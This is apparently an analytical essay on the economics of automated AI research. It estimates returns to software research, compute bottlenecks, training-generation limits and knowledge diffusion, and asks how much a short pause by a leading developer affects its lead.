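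Naam also argues that sustaining the current pace takes ever more resources, because training and longer reasoning both have steeply diminishing returns. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* describes similar work by Luis Garicano and Alex Imas. They find that each unit of AI progress has cost more than the last and conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find.

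Naam estimates that the loop is five to ten times too weak to sustain itself, which he calls a tentative calibration. If a loop needs an r of 1 to sustain itself, his estimate implies an r of 0.1 to 0.2. With λ at 0.15 and β at 1, a four-week delay would leave a gap of about 0.05 doublings after two years, half as much as in the earlier example. A 20% advantage in chips would eventually improve the software level by only about 3%. If Naam is right, neither a short pause nor a modest advantage in compute changes the software gap much.

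### Weaknesses in Naam's evidence

All of Naam's data come from a time when people still do essential parts of the research. The result by Aghion, Jones and Jones predicts a weak loop under those conditions, even if the fully automated one would be strong. His measurements are therefore better evidence about the present than about r after full automation. He replies that diminishing returns would remain even if AI did all the research and coding, which is true but doesn't show that β would exceed λ. His estimate is on the low side even for the present. Cunningham and colleagues also conclude that the loop doesn't sustain itself, but they estimate that it has about 60% of the strength needed and is getting stronger.

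The comparison of tokens with experiments is weaker than it looks. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's median researcher was spending more than $600 a day on AI agents by mid-August, and those at the 90th percentile more than $7,000. The growth in tokens may partly reflect a few heavy users still learning what the agents are good for. The count of experiments also ignores their quality. OpenAI describes compute as another limit on progress, and if a shortage of chips limits the number of experiments, the low exponent reflects that shortage as well as any shortage of good ideas.

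Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next “scaling law”* takes a more favourable view of large groups of agents. It argues that dividing a task among hundreds or thousands of agents turns more compute into better performance, at least up to a point. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that about 10,000 agents had solved a famous mathematical problem, the Navier–Stokes problem, in 88 hours. Naam responds that the size of the group is little evidence of what the additional agents contributed. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, whom Noahpinion quotes, makes a different argument from the same result. In 2023, AI models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers. Patel thinks AI research could change just as abruptly because, like mathematics, it has answers that a system can check and practise on. If he is right, a flat trend in short research tasks over seven months is a poor guide to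 the next few years.

Naam also saw no sign that AI progress was accelerating, but METR has since reported evidence that it was. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* (2026) quotes METR's finding that, as of October 2026, Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. METR concluded that faster growth in training compute was not the cause and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Much of the underlying data is secret, and some critics point out that Anthropic's spending on compute has grown even faster than its capabilities. Training is only one use of that compute, so METR and these critics could both be right. Overcoming Bias' *How Low-Dimensional Is Intelligence?* lists other sceptical readings, including a one-time jump and companies optimising for the measures themselves.

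If the doubling is real, it counts against Naam's claim that nothing had sped up, but it doesn't establish that r is above 1. AI assistance would initially double the pace whether progress later accelerated or slowed. Telling the two apart would require seeing whether the pace kept rising with a fixed stock of chips, but Anthropic's stock has been growing throughout.

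## Evidence on returns to software research

Estimates of r come from years in which people did the research and developers kept buying compute. No developer has yet run a fully automated research loop on a fixed stock of chips. Applying the estimates to an automated loop assumes that doubling research effort improves software by the same amount whether people or machines do the research.

### How researchers estimate r

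To estimate r, researchers need records of both software progress and research effort. They usually measure progress by how much compute it takes to train a model to a fixed level of performance, and often measure effort by counting the people who have published papers in the field. They then look for the values of λ and β that make the growth equation fit both records.

If software has improved at a steady rate, the growth equation reduces to Jones's steady-growth rule. Rearranging that rule gives

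r = λ/β = (growth rate of software) / (growth rate of research effort)

Forethought cites an Epoch AI finding that image-recognition software doubled in efficiency about every nine months from 2012 to 2022. Over that period, r would be 2 if research effort had doubled every 18 months, and 1 if it had doubled every nine months.

From a period of steady growth, researchers can estimate only r, the ratio of λ to β. A λ of 1.4 with a β of 1 fits the same record as a λ of 0.7 with a β of 0.5, but progress would take twice as long to reach any given pace with the second pair. To estimate λ and β separately, researchers would need data on how progress responded when research effort suddenly rose or fell. Chan and colleagues' figure of about 17 months to reach a tenfold pace is therefore less secure than their claim that r is above 1.

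The published estimates start from broad assumptions about λ and β and update them on the data. This gives a central estimate and a 90% credible interval, a range that has a 90% chance of containing the true value if the model is right.

### The estimates so far

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, who wrote the Forethought report, collected estimates that Epoch AI had made for five kinds of software.

| Field | Central estimate of r |
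|---|---|
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error), measured by the data it needs | 1.6 |
| Programs that test whether a logical formula can be true | 3.5 |
| Linear programming, a standard method of optimisation | 1.1 |

They give most weight to image recognition, whose estimate has a 90% range from 0.8 to 2.4, because it is the closest of the five to frontier AI. They also give a cruder estimate for algorithms of every kind, which they warn deserves particular caution. The median class of algorithm became 28% more efficient each year on large problems, while the numbers of American programmers and computer science graduates grew by about 7% a year, which gives an r of about 4.

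Chan and colleagues rely on newer estimates that Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill made in 2025 for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by the number of paper authors in each field. Their central estimates run from 1.2 to 1.9, and the three credible intervals are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21. The first two intervals include values below 1, at which the automated loop would slow down, and the interval for language models starts just above 1.

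Acceleration can be more likely than not even when the interval includes 1. If the uncertainty in the first interval is spread evenly on a ratio scale, about three quarters of the probability lies above 1. But that figure assumes the model and the data are correct. The estimates for different fields also use the same equation and similar measures of effort, so their agreement could partly reflect shared errors.

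The Forethought report adjusts its estimates of r by amounts based on judgement rather than measurement. Eth and Davidson think r could be up to twice as high after counting later improvements, such as fine-tuning and tools built around a model, which combine with better training methods. Counting new abilities as well as efficiency could raise it by up to a factor of two again, which gives a best guess of about 1 to 4. They then reduce this to about 0.5 to 2 because the estimates come from a period of growing compute, when researchers could pick the easy ideas at each new scale. The geometric midpoint of the reduced range is 1. These adjustments matter more than the choice of field.

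### Which way the errors run

Growth in compute probably makes estimates of r too high. Developers hired more researchers and bought more chips at the same time, so a model that includes only researchers attributes to them progress that came from the chips.

Epoch AI illustrates this with *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, in which Hans Gundlach and colleagues compared the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. With a small training budget, the Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient. With 30 times as much compute, it was 26 times as efficient. Extending the trend to a budget of 10^23 operations, about five orders of magnitude beyond the experiments, gives an advantage of more than 20,000 times. A developer that switched to the Transformer and then bought more chips would have seen its measured efficiency rise for years without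 any new ideas. That source of progress would end when its stock of chips stopped growing.

Spending on data could cause a similar error. Ho, who also wrote the Epoch AI essay, thinks much of what researchers call algorithmic progress may come from better training data, on which OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars. Counting authors leaves out that spending. If it grew faster than the number of authors, effort grew faster than measured and r is lower than it looks.

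Other omissions make r look too low. Most estimates ignore gains from post-training, the work developers do on a model after its main training run. In the estimates that Epoch AI lists, a single post-training technique usually improves a model as much as multiplying its training compute by 5 to 30 would. The older estimates for language models also assume that software improves threefold each year, whereas Ho's best guess is tenfold. He expects that correction to raise r several-fold. Under the steady-growth formula, r would only roughly double, because a threefold improvement is 1.6 doublings and a tenfold one is 3.3. Ho is unsure how fast software was improving before post-training became important, and the correction may not apply to the whole period.

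Chan and colleagues add that r would also be higher if, as Tadepalli argues, extra researchers are a poor substitute for better ones.

The remaining problems could push r in either direction:

- Existing estimates measure the compute needed to train a model, but the number of automated researchers depends on the compute needed to run one. Nobody knows whether research effort improves the two at similar rates.
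- Counting authors in one field leaves out people in neighbouring fields whose ideas it uses. Because r is a ratio of growth rates, a constant undercount would do no harm. If the neighbouring fields grew more slowly, true effort grew more slowly too, and r is higher than the estimate. If they grew faster, it is lower.

Economists have tested this equation where growth is a few per cent a year, but modellers apply it to full automation, which might multiply research labour hundreds of times within weeks. The equation implies that infinite labour would bring infinite progress immediately, but researchers must solve some problems in sequence and wait for some experiments to finish. The equation is therefore probably least reliable in the first weeks after automation, when a short delay would happen.

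Ho concludes that a software intelligence explosion is less likely than he thought before he looked into these problems, mainly because he expects compute to limit progress. He still puts the chance of a 100,000-fold software improvement in one year at about 15%. At his estimated rate, that improvement would take five years.

### Whether the present loop sustains itself

r describes a fully automated research loop. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether today's loop, in which people still do part of the work, is strong enough to keep accelerating. They call acceleration self-sustaining when AI systems can keep speeding up AI progress without any growth in outside inputs such as human labour and training compute. Full automation isn't necessary for this and wouldn't guarantee it, because ideas could still get harder to find too quickly.

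Their condition uses elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity that follows from a 1% change in another. The loop sustains itself if the product of three elasticities is above 1:

(return to research) × (response of research effort to AI capability) × (response of AI capability to software efficiency) > 1

The return to research is still the ratio of growth rates from the steady-growth formula, but research effort now includes experiment compute as well as people. Cunningham and colleagues assume that software efficiency tripled each year and that staff and experiment compute also roughly tripled, which gives a return of about 1.

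For the third elasticity, they use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Their estimate of 6.5 means that each doubling of training compute adds about 4.5 points, and they assume that a doubling of software efficiency adds the same. With a return to research of 1, the loop therefore sustains itself if a 4.5-point rise doubles the effective research effort, which is roughly 15% more effort per point.

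The remaining elasticity, the response of research effort to better AI, is the hardest to measure. Cunningham and colleagues make a rough estimate from Anthropic's models. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 together with Anthropic's first coding agent. At that time, studies had found no clear benefit from AI in software engineering. By April 2026, Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point. That is 60% of the rate required for the loop, which would have meant a roughly tenfold gain.

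They think even the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate. METR's survey of technical workers found self-reported gains of only 1.4 to 2 times. Engineering is only part of research, so making engineers four times as productive increases total research effort less than fourfold.

But the result is sensitive to the assumed rate of software progress. If software efficiency grows tenfold a year, as Ho guesses, and research effort still triples, the return to research is about 2.1 and the loop needs only about 7% a point. The fourfold gain would then be enough, but a twofold gain, at about 4% a point, would still be too small. The available evidence doesn't rule out either rate of software progress. Research effort has probably also grown more than threefold a year recently, which would lower the return again.

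Another calculation gives a similar result. If developers divide their research budgets efficiently, the response of research effort to better AI equals the share of the budget spent on running AI researchers, multiplied by a number for how well capability substitutes for extra copies. Cunningham and colleagues use older studies to put that number at 0.15 to 0.3. For the response to reach the required 0.15, a developer would have to spend at least half of its research budget on running AI researchers if the number is 0.3, and all of it if the number is 0.15. No developer publishes this share.

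They expect the loop to get stronger. The 9% is an average over more than a year, so the gain may have been higher toward the end. For example, if productivity had doubled over the last four points, the gain would be about 19% a point, and the loop would already sustain itself at the current margin.

Even a loop that passes the test might accelerate only for a while. Cunningham and colleagues describe a case in which AI improves only one of two processes that a developer needs. If each process uses half the compute, making the first one infinitely efficient would only halve the total compute needed. Progress would jump and then stall until AI could also improve the second process. They also think AI may improve fastest at tasks whose answers are easy to check, such as optimising code. A leader could then open a large gap in those tasks and a much smaller one in the broader abilities that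 affect the economy.

If AI did all the research and experiment compute were no obstacle, research effort would double whenever software efficiency did. The second and third elasticities would then multiply to 1, and the condition for acceleration would become r above 1. Cunningham and colleagues' return to research is about 1, so their estimates put the automated loop at the threshold between acceleration and slowdown, and a small error in any input could change the result.

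### What developers report about their own automation

Anthropic and OpenAI publish figures on how much of their research AI now does. According to Chan and colleagues, Anthropic found that the share of its research and development work done by AI with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% by August. Anthropic notes that its own models made the ratings. People still supervised that work, which is consistent with Naam's observation that none of it was fully autonomous.

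Anthropic also reports that AI wrote over 80% of its approved code by May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025. The number of lines each engineer adds per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. More code doesn't necessarily mean more progress. A more relevant test compared Claude with human researchers at choosing the next step in a research project. Models from 2025 beat the humans about half the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026.

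OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months, so the share must have been at most 1% at the start. The increase suggests that OpenAI finds the agents useful, but it also counts as a large increase in research effort. If software progress hasn't accelerated to match, the ratio of progress to effort has fallen, and estimates of r from this period would be lower than the older ones.

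According to Cunningham and colleagues, recent models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours on optimisation problems, but fail most of the difficult debugging problems that developers set them. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, still fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers can solve in hours or days.

These figures bear more directly on λ than on r, because they measure how far automation has gone and r concerns what happens when it is complete. If a fourfold gain in research effort had produced the doubled pace that METR found at Anthropic, λ would be about 0.5, close to the 0.6 in Forethought's simulation and far below Chan and colleagues' 1.40. Both inputs are rough, and the fourfold figure is probably too high, which would make the true λ larger.

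Developers could do much more to narrow the range of estimates for r. Chan and colleagues want them to report how they divide research spending among people, experiments and running automated researchers. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies give randomly chosen teams more labour or more compute and compare the results. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much faster their teams would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

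### What the range means for a four-week delay

The table compares two developers that are identical except that one makes no progress for the first four weeks after full automation. It uses values of r from across Ho and Whitfill's intervals, holds λ at 0.6, sets β to match each r, and starts from a doubling time of 4.5 months. The figures are calculated from the growth equation.

| r | Leader's pace multiplier after one year | Capability gap after one year | Gap in old-pace months |
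|---|---|---|---|
| 0.38 | 0.4 | 1.05 | 0.3 |
| 0.73 | 0.7 | 1.11 | 0.7 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.15 | 0.9 |
| 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.19 | 1.1 |
| 1.9 | 2.1 | 1.33 | 1.9 |
| 3.2 | 4.2 | 1.7 | 3.5 |

After a year, even the highest value of r leaves the follower only three and a half months of progress behind, measured at the old pace. The paths for different values of r separate later. In the equation, progress becomes infinite in a little under 16 months with r at 3.2, in 23 months at 1.9, and in more than five years at 1.2. If r is below 1, the gap keeps shrinking.

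If automated researchers make progress eight times as fast from the first day, the leader and follower separate sooner, because every change the equation describes takes an eighth of the time. Six months after the leader starts, its software level is about 1.6 times the follower's if r is 0.73, and about 37 times if r is 1.2. Both values of r lie inside the first of Ho and Whitfill's credible intervals, so the existing data can't determine which of these gaps a four-week pause would produce.

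The 37-fold gap equals about 23 months of progress at the old pace, but it depends on r, the measure of returns to software research, staying at 1.2 throughout. In Forethought's simulation, r falls as software nears its limit, and the gap peaks at only eight to ten months.

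## Evidence on whether fixed compute slows the loop

The growth equation includes only the chips used to run automated researchers. Those researchers also need chips to test their ideas, and the developer needs more to train the resulting model. If the stock of chips stays fixed, millions of researchers could wait for experiments, and progress could stop speeding up even if r is well above 1.

### One stock of chips with three uses

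Developers divide their research compute between running AI researchers, running experiments and training the final model. Most experiments are training runs for models that the developer never releases. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its research and development compute in 2024 for experiments and 10% for final training runs. Estimates for Chinese companies are similar. Cunningham and colleagues found no data on the share used to run AI researchers.

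At those proportions, a developer that gave up final training would have only 11% more compute for experiments. It could also take chips from its customers, but Chan and colleagues' estimate of a workforce of millions already assumes those chips are running the researchers, so moving any of them to experiments would reduce the number of researchers.

### How far researchers can replace experiments

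Suppose automation gives a developer a hundred times as much research labour and no more chips for experiments. The extra researchers can choose experiments more carefully, catch mistakes before a run starts and learn more from each result. How much this helps depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily research labour can replace experiment compute. Economists often use this formula for research effort, F:

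F = (γ × K^((σ − 1)/σ) + (1 − γ) × L^((σ − 1)/σ))^(σ/(σ − 1))

K is experiment compute, L is research labour and γ is the weight on compute. When σ is 1, the formula becomes K^γ × L^(1 − γ). F replaces E in the growth equation.

In the table, compute and labour have equal weight and both start at one unit, but only labour increases. The last column shows the most that extra labour could speed up progress, calculated by raising the highest possible research effort to the power λ, with λ at Forethought's value of 0.6.

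| σ | Effort with 10 times the labour | Effort with 100 times the labour | Effort with unlimited labour | Highest pace, relative to the old one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | no limit | no limit |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | no limit | no limit |
| 0.8 | 2.7 | 5.3 | 16 | 5.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Any σ below 1 puts a ceiling on research effort, but the height of the ceiling depends heavily on σ. At 0.5, a hundred times the labour produces only 9% more research effort than ten times the labour. At 0.9, the ceiling on effort is 512 times its starting level, so the pace of research could rise about fortyfold before a shortage of experiments stopped it rising further. Much of an intelligence explosion could happen before a developer noticed a ceiling that high.

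The pace wouldn't stay at the ceiling either. Ideas keep getting harder to find, so once research effort stops growing, progress slows. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu work out when acceleration can continue on fixed compute:

- If σ is above 1, r must be above 1, as in the simple growth equation.
- If σ is exactly 1, r must be above 1/(1 − γ). With equal weights, the threshold is 2, which is higher than all three of Ho and Whitfill's central estimates.
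- If σ is below 1, β must be negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu find this "fairly implausible", because a fixed team of human researchers could then produce an explosion too.

### Two estimates of σ from the same four companies

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from 27 observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. When wages rise relative to the price of compute, a company that can easily replace people with chips will buy many more chips per employee. If the relative wage rises by 1% and compute per employee rises by 2%, σ is 2.

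Two fitted versions of the research formula give different values of σ. The raw-compute version uses experiment compute as K and gives 2.58, which would make labour and compute good substitutes. The frontier-experiment version instead uses the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest training runs. It gives −0.10, which is impossible in the model but statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

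Whether the spending data suggest that compute can substitute for researchers depends on whether we measure compute or frontier experiments, because compute got cheaper while the experiments got more expensive. If the price of compute halves and a frontier training run uses ten times as much of it, a full-scale experiment costs five times as much. Over the decade, the companies spent a growing share of their research money on compute and a shrinking share on wages. Spending a larger share on something as it gets cheaper is a sign of substitution. But if the companies were buying frontier experiments, they spent a growing share on something whose price was rising faster than wages, which companies do when they can't easily manage without it.

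Whitfill and Wu repeated both estimates with different data and methods.

| Data or method | σ, raw compute | σ, frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards only | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Local wages used to isolate changes in labour costs | 2.77 | 0.13 |

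The frontier-experiment estimate of σ stays near or below zero throughout. The raw-compute estimate drops below 1 when the compute prices change, which formally rules out continued acceleration for any positive β. In practice, a σ of 0.89 would hardly matter, because with equal weights the pace could still rise about thirtyfold before acceleration stopped.

Neither version is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no direct data on experiment compute, so they assumed it was a third of training compute at every company in every year, based on one news report about OpenAI in 2024. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's experiments that year used nine times as much compute as training, though the two sources may define the categories differently. A constant error in the ratio would not affect the results, because the method uses only changes over time. But if the ratio changed, the frontier-experiment estimate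 could be badly wrong, as Whitfill and Wu acknowledge.

The assumption also means that the number of frontier experiments never changes in their data, so the estimate depends entirely on how headcount moved with wages, chip prices and the size of training runs. The raw-compute version has better data but fails a simple check. If it were correct, adding the size of training runs to the regression should not have changed σ, but σ fell from 2.58 to about zero.

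Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call Whitfill and Wu's findings inconclusive. One reason to doubt a σ of zero is METR's finding that Anthropic's pace of improvement had doubled, mostly because of AI. With σ at zero, AI labour could have contributed only if labour was still scarcer than experiments, or if AI made each experiment more useful.

### Smaller and cheaper experiments

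If researchers can predict how a technique will behave in a frontier model from a run a thousandth of the size, the same chips allow a thousand times as many useful experiments. Whitfill and Wu include this extrapolation in their formula as a multiplier on the number of experiments. A constant multiplier changes neither σ nor the conditions for acceleration, since human researchers already extrapolate from small runs.

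If AI researchers kept getting better at learning from smaller experiments, they could run more useful experiments on a fixed stock of chips. In the growth equation, with r at 1.2 and σ below 1, each doubling of the software level would have to cut the size of a useful experiment by at least 44% for progress to keep accelerating. Nobody has measured whether AI can do this, and runs below some size are too small to be informative.

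Past results from small runs have also been misleading. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate by Gundlach and colleagues that better algorithms multiplied the efficiency of the main training run by 1.5 each year at small scale and by 2.5 at frontier scale. A researcher who looked only at small runs would have seen less than half of the efficiency doublings and underrated the Transformer.

Better software may not overcome a fixed supply of compute. It reduces the compute needed for an experiment at a given capability level, but developers also use it to build more capable models. Whitfill and Wu point out that an efficiency gain improves a frontier training run and its experiments in the same proportion. If a developer's chips allow three frontier-scale experiments before efficiency doubles, they allow three afterwards, each with a more capable model. The developer could instead run six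 experiments at the old capability level, but this helps only if the lessons carry over to more capable models.

Some research needs few large experiments. Testing a way to make a finished model run faster, for example, takes much less compute than testing a redesign of its architecture. A shortage of experiment compute would therefore slow some kinds of software progress long before others.

The compute available for final training can also limit progress. In an extreme case that Cunningham and colleagues describe, capability equals training compute multiplied by either the software level or training compute, whichever is smaller. If training compute is fixed, better software stops helping once the software level equals training compute. A leader would stop improving at that point, and a follower four weeks behind would catch up four weeks later.

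### Cheaper researchers and more capable ones

Tadepalli's October 2026 paper covers the chips that run AI researchers and leaves out experiments. It treats AI research as a large set of tasks. Capability is the share of those tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is AI's output per unit of compute. The tasks are poor substitutes for one another, so excellent code can't make up for a bad choice of research question.

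Suppose a developer employs 100 people, AI can do half of the tasks, and its chips can run AI equal to another 300 people. With an elasticity of 0.5 between tasks, Tadepalli's formula gives the research output of 300 people. Improving the AI changes this as follows:

- If AI becomes ten times as efficient, output rises to 387.
- If AI can do three quarters of the tasks instead of half, output rises to 400.
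- If both happen, output rises to 1,231.

If only the AI's efficiency improves, output in this example can't exceed 400, because people still have to do half of the tasks. If only its capability improves, the same chips cover more tasks without adding any researchers, so output can't exceed the combined total of people and AI, which is also 400.

Efficiency and capability improvements therefore each need a return above 1 for progress to keep accelerating. The efficiency return, r, is measured by the compute needed to run a model. The capability return is the number of times the ceiling set by human-only tasks doubles when total research effort doubles. In the long run, the smaller return determines the pace.

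Tadepalli estimates that AI gets about 2.5 times as efficient each year while research staff grow about 2.4-fold, which gives an efficiency return of 1.07. For the capability return, he compares METR's measurements of the length of tasks that AI can complete with the spread of human completion times on METR's tasks. He estimates that each doubling of the length automates about 60% of the remaining human work. After removing the part due to growing compute, he gets a capability return of 3.45.

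Both estimates are uncertain. When Tadepalli drew the inputs at random from plausible ranges, both returns were above 1 in 49% of draws, and efficiency had the lower return in 80%. He warns that 49% is not the probability of an intelligence explosion. The figure is too high if experiment compute is also a limit. Some tasks always remain for people in his model, so it describes the approach to full automation better than what happens afterward.

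Under the central estimate, each doubling of total research effort would raise the pace of progress by only about 5% in the long run. A thousandfold increase in effort would make progress about 1.6 times as fast, and a four-week delay would then amount to about a month and a half of progress at the earlier pace. The model sets no ceiling in this case, but the gap grows so slowly that a ceiling would make little difference. At the top of Tadepalli's range for the efficiency return, 2.5, the pace would more than double with every doubling of effort.

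### Training runs and the time between generations

Money and chips can't remove every wait, including the three months or more that training a frontier model can take. Among the loops Ord compares that could feed AI research, designing better chipmaking machines takes decades, improving the main training run takes months, and rewriting the software around a finished model can take seconds. He expects the very short loops to run out of improvements quickly if nothing else about the model changes.

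Ord thinks a lower limit on the time between generations is particularly likely. What it does to the pace depends on how much each generation improves on the last:

doubling time = generation time / log₂(improvement per generation)

If each generation takes three months and quadruples the software level, the level doubles every 1.5 months. Chan and colleagues' starting doubling time is 4.5 months, so the pace multiplier would be 3. It would stay at 3 unless the generations got shorter or the improvements got larger. Ord finds a constant proportional improvement per generation plausible. In that case, the pace climbs while developers shorten the loop, levels off at a faster, steady rate, and then falls as software approaches its limits.

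Better software can also shorten training. A developer that doubles its training efficiency could train the same model in half the time, but would give up the better model that a full-length run would produce. Ord expects the gains in speed to reach a limit eventually. He suggests requiring frontier companies to report their generation times, with separate figures for the main training run and the later reinforcement learning.

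### Too many researchers at once

Phil Trammell's worry about dividing and combining the work of millions of virtual researchers would apply even if chips were unlimited. *Balancing innovation and assimilation in research communities* (2026) models one reason for this worry. Researchers have to learn what others have found before they can add to it, and this takes more of their time the faster the field moves. In the model, a small group at the front makes most of the discoveries, and the speed of progress grows with the square root of the number of researchers, so a hundred times as many researchers make progress ten times as fast.

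In the growth equation, this is a λ of 0.5. It lowers r and weakens acceleration, but it doesn't cap the pace, since the square root keeps growing. The model describes human communities, and copies of an AI might absorb one another's results much faster than people do.

Sequential work limits how much extra researchers can speed up a project. If a tenth of a project's time goes to steps that must happen one after another, extra researchers can make it at most ten times as fast. A four-week delay would then be worth at most about nine months of progress at the old pace. Researchers that think faster could shorten the sequential thinking, but they would still have to wait for experiments and training runs.

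### A pace that stalls at three times the old one

Suppose one of these limits holds the pace at three times the old one, and a developer stops for four weeks, or 0.92 months, while an identical rival carries on. The gap can't exceed 3 × 0.92, or about 2.8 months of progress at the old pace. With an old doubling time of 4.5 months, the rival's software level is at most about 1.5 times the developer's. This ratio stays constant while the pace does and shrinks when the pace falls. Without a cap, the same delay produced a gap of more than seven months of progress at the old pace once the pace reached ten times the old one, and the gap was still growing.

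This calculation assumes smooth progress. If the pace of 3 comes from fourfold improvements every three months, the software level rises in steps. The rival is then four times as capable for four weeks, a gap equal to nine months of progress at the old pace, and the two are level for the next nine weeks. The average gap is still about 2.8 months, but a company or country that needed only a brief advantage could act during those four weeks.

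A cap gives much less protection against a recurring delay than against a one-time delay. If the developer adds a four-week review to each three-month generation, its pace falls from 3 times the old pace to about 2.3 times. After a year it is behind by about eight months of progress at the old pace, and it falls behind by about the same amount each year after that.

The value of extra chips also depends on what sets the cap. If generations can't be shorter than three months, extra chips help only if they make each generation better. If experiments are the limit, the cap rises with the number of chips, and compute again matters more than the starting date. With λ at 0.6, a developer with twice its rival's experiment compute could progress at about 4.5 times the old pace while the rival stayed at 3 times. The developer with more compute would then make up a four-week delay in about eight weeks.

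## Whether followers can copy faster than the leader accelerates

In every calculation so far, the follower has relied only on its own research, but real followers also learn from the leader. If they learn fast enough, they can close a gap that would otherwise widen under the growth equation. How much a short delay matters therefore depends partly on whether the leader's knowledge reaches followers faster than the leader speeds up.

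### How knowledge reaches a follower

AI developers watch one another's products, read the same papers, reuse the same software and hire from the same pool of researchers. Burtsev lists all of these among the ways one developer's progress speeds up another's. Once a rival has shown that a method works at scale, a follower also knows that the target is reachable and can skip many of the failed experiments that came before it.

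Developers can also copy a rival's model without the rival's consent through distillation, which means training their own model on the rival model's outputs. According to Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition between the United States and China, Chinese companies have opened thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect the outputs of American models, and they also use American models as tools in their own research. Anthropic sells such models and campaigns for tighter export controls, so it has an interest in this account, and the paper doesn't estimate how much distillation contributes to China's progress. But the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, an August 2026 post that calls for American companies to slow down, also attributes much of that progress to distillation and to algorithms that Americans discovered.

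Stealing a finished model would close most of a software gap at once. The AI Futures Project thinks American companies are far from being able to keep out a determined state, so China might obtain superhuman systems right after an American company built them. If so, a leader that slowed down while it improved its security could end up with a larger lead than one that raced.

A leader can close some of these channels. Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 only to selected partners, and a follower can't distil a model without querying it. A shortage of chips also holds a follower back. Anthropic says distillation and evasion of export controls have helped Chinese developers stay close even though they have far fewer chips. But it argues that better algorithms can't replace chips, because developers need chips for the experiments that produce those algorithms. It expects an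 advantage in chips to compound as AI does more of the research. In the growth equation, that compounding continues without limit only if r is above 1.

### Why a halted leader stays ahead for longer than its lead

Gan models a follower that advances in two ways at once:

follower's speed = a + δ × G

Here a is the speed of the follower's own research, G is the gap between the two sides, and δ is the diffusion rate. (Ord's equation used the same letter for the productivity of research.) The follower's own research adds a fixed amount of progress each month, while copying closes a fixed share of the remaining gap.

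If the leader halts, the gap shrinks at that speed, and copying fades as the gap closes. Starting from a gap of G₀, it draws level after

T = (1/δ) × ln(1 + u), where u = δ × G₀ / a

The number u compares copying with the follower's own research at the moment the leader stops. If the follower had been keeping pace until then, it was moving at a + δG₀, so it was G₀/(a + δG₀) months behind. Dividing the catch-up time by this lead gives

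T / lead = (1 + u) × ln(1 + u) / u

This ratio is 1 for a follower that copies nothing, and it rises as copying becomes more important. Suppose a follower is six months behind when the leader stops and needs twelve months to catch up. The gap shrinks to 3.5 months' worth of progress after three months, 1.9 after six, and 0.7 after nine. The follower closes more than two thirds of the gap in the first six months.

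The formula can also be solved for the diffusion rate, given a lead and a catch-up time. Gan uses leads of four, six and eight months and a catch-up time of twelve months. The last two columns below show his results converted to yearly rates.

| Lead | Share of follower's progress from copying | Diffusion rate per year | Time for copying alone to halve the gap to a halted leader |
|---|---|---|---|
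| 4 months | 94% | 2.8 | 3 months |
| 6 months | 80% | 1.6 | 5 months |
| 8 months | 58% | 0.9 | 9.5 months |

The rate applies continuously to whatever gap remains, so even a rate above 1 closes less than the whole gap in a year. At 1.6 a year, copying alone would close about 80% of the gap to a halted leader in that time. In a fuller version of the model, where research speeds up as systems improve, Gan gets a rate of 10.6% a month, or about 1.3 a year.

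These rates are less precise than they look. They use leads and a catch-up time from the AI Futures Project, which estimates that the United States is about four to eight months ahead of China and that China would need roughly a year to catch up if the United States halted. Both numbers are the group's judgements, published in a post it wrote in about a week. If the catch-up time were nine months instead of twelve, a six-month lead would imply a diffusion rate of 1.2 instead of 1.6. Gan describes the share of progress from copying as an implication of his model, not a measurement.

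In the model, if a leader that is six months ahead pauses for four weeks, its lead falls to about 5.1 months of progress. The lead grows back once the leader resumes, because the narrower gap gives the follower less to copy and so slows it down. At a steady pace, the leader recovers about four fifths of the loss within a year. It would recover none of the loss against a rival that copied nothing and matched its speed through its own research.

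A follower that copies less also catches up faster during a long halt. Gan keeps the lag at six months and varies the share of the follower's initial progress that comes from copying. The follower needs 12 months to catch up when that share is 81%, 7.6 months when it is 41%, and 6 months when it is zero.

If the leader slows down without stopping, the gap drifts towards a resting value:

resting gap = (leader's speed − a) / δ

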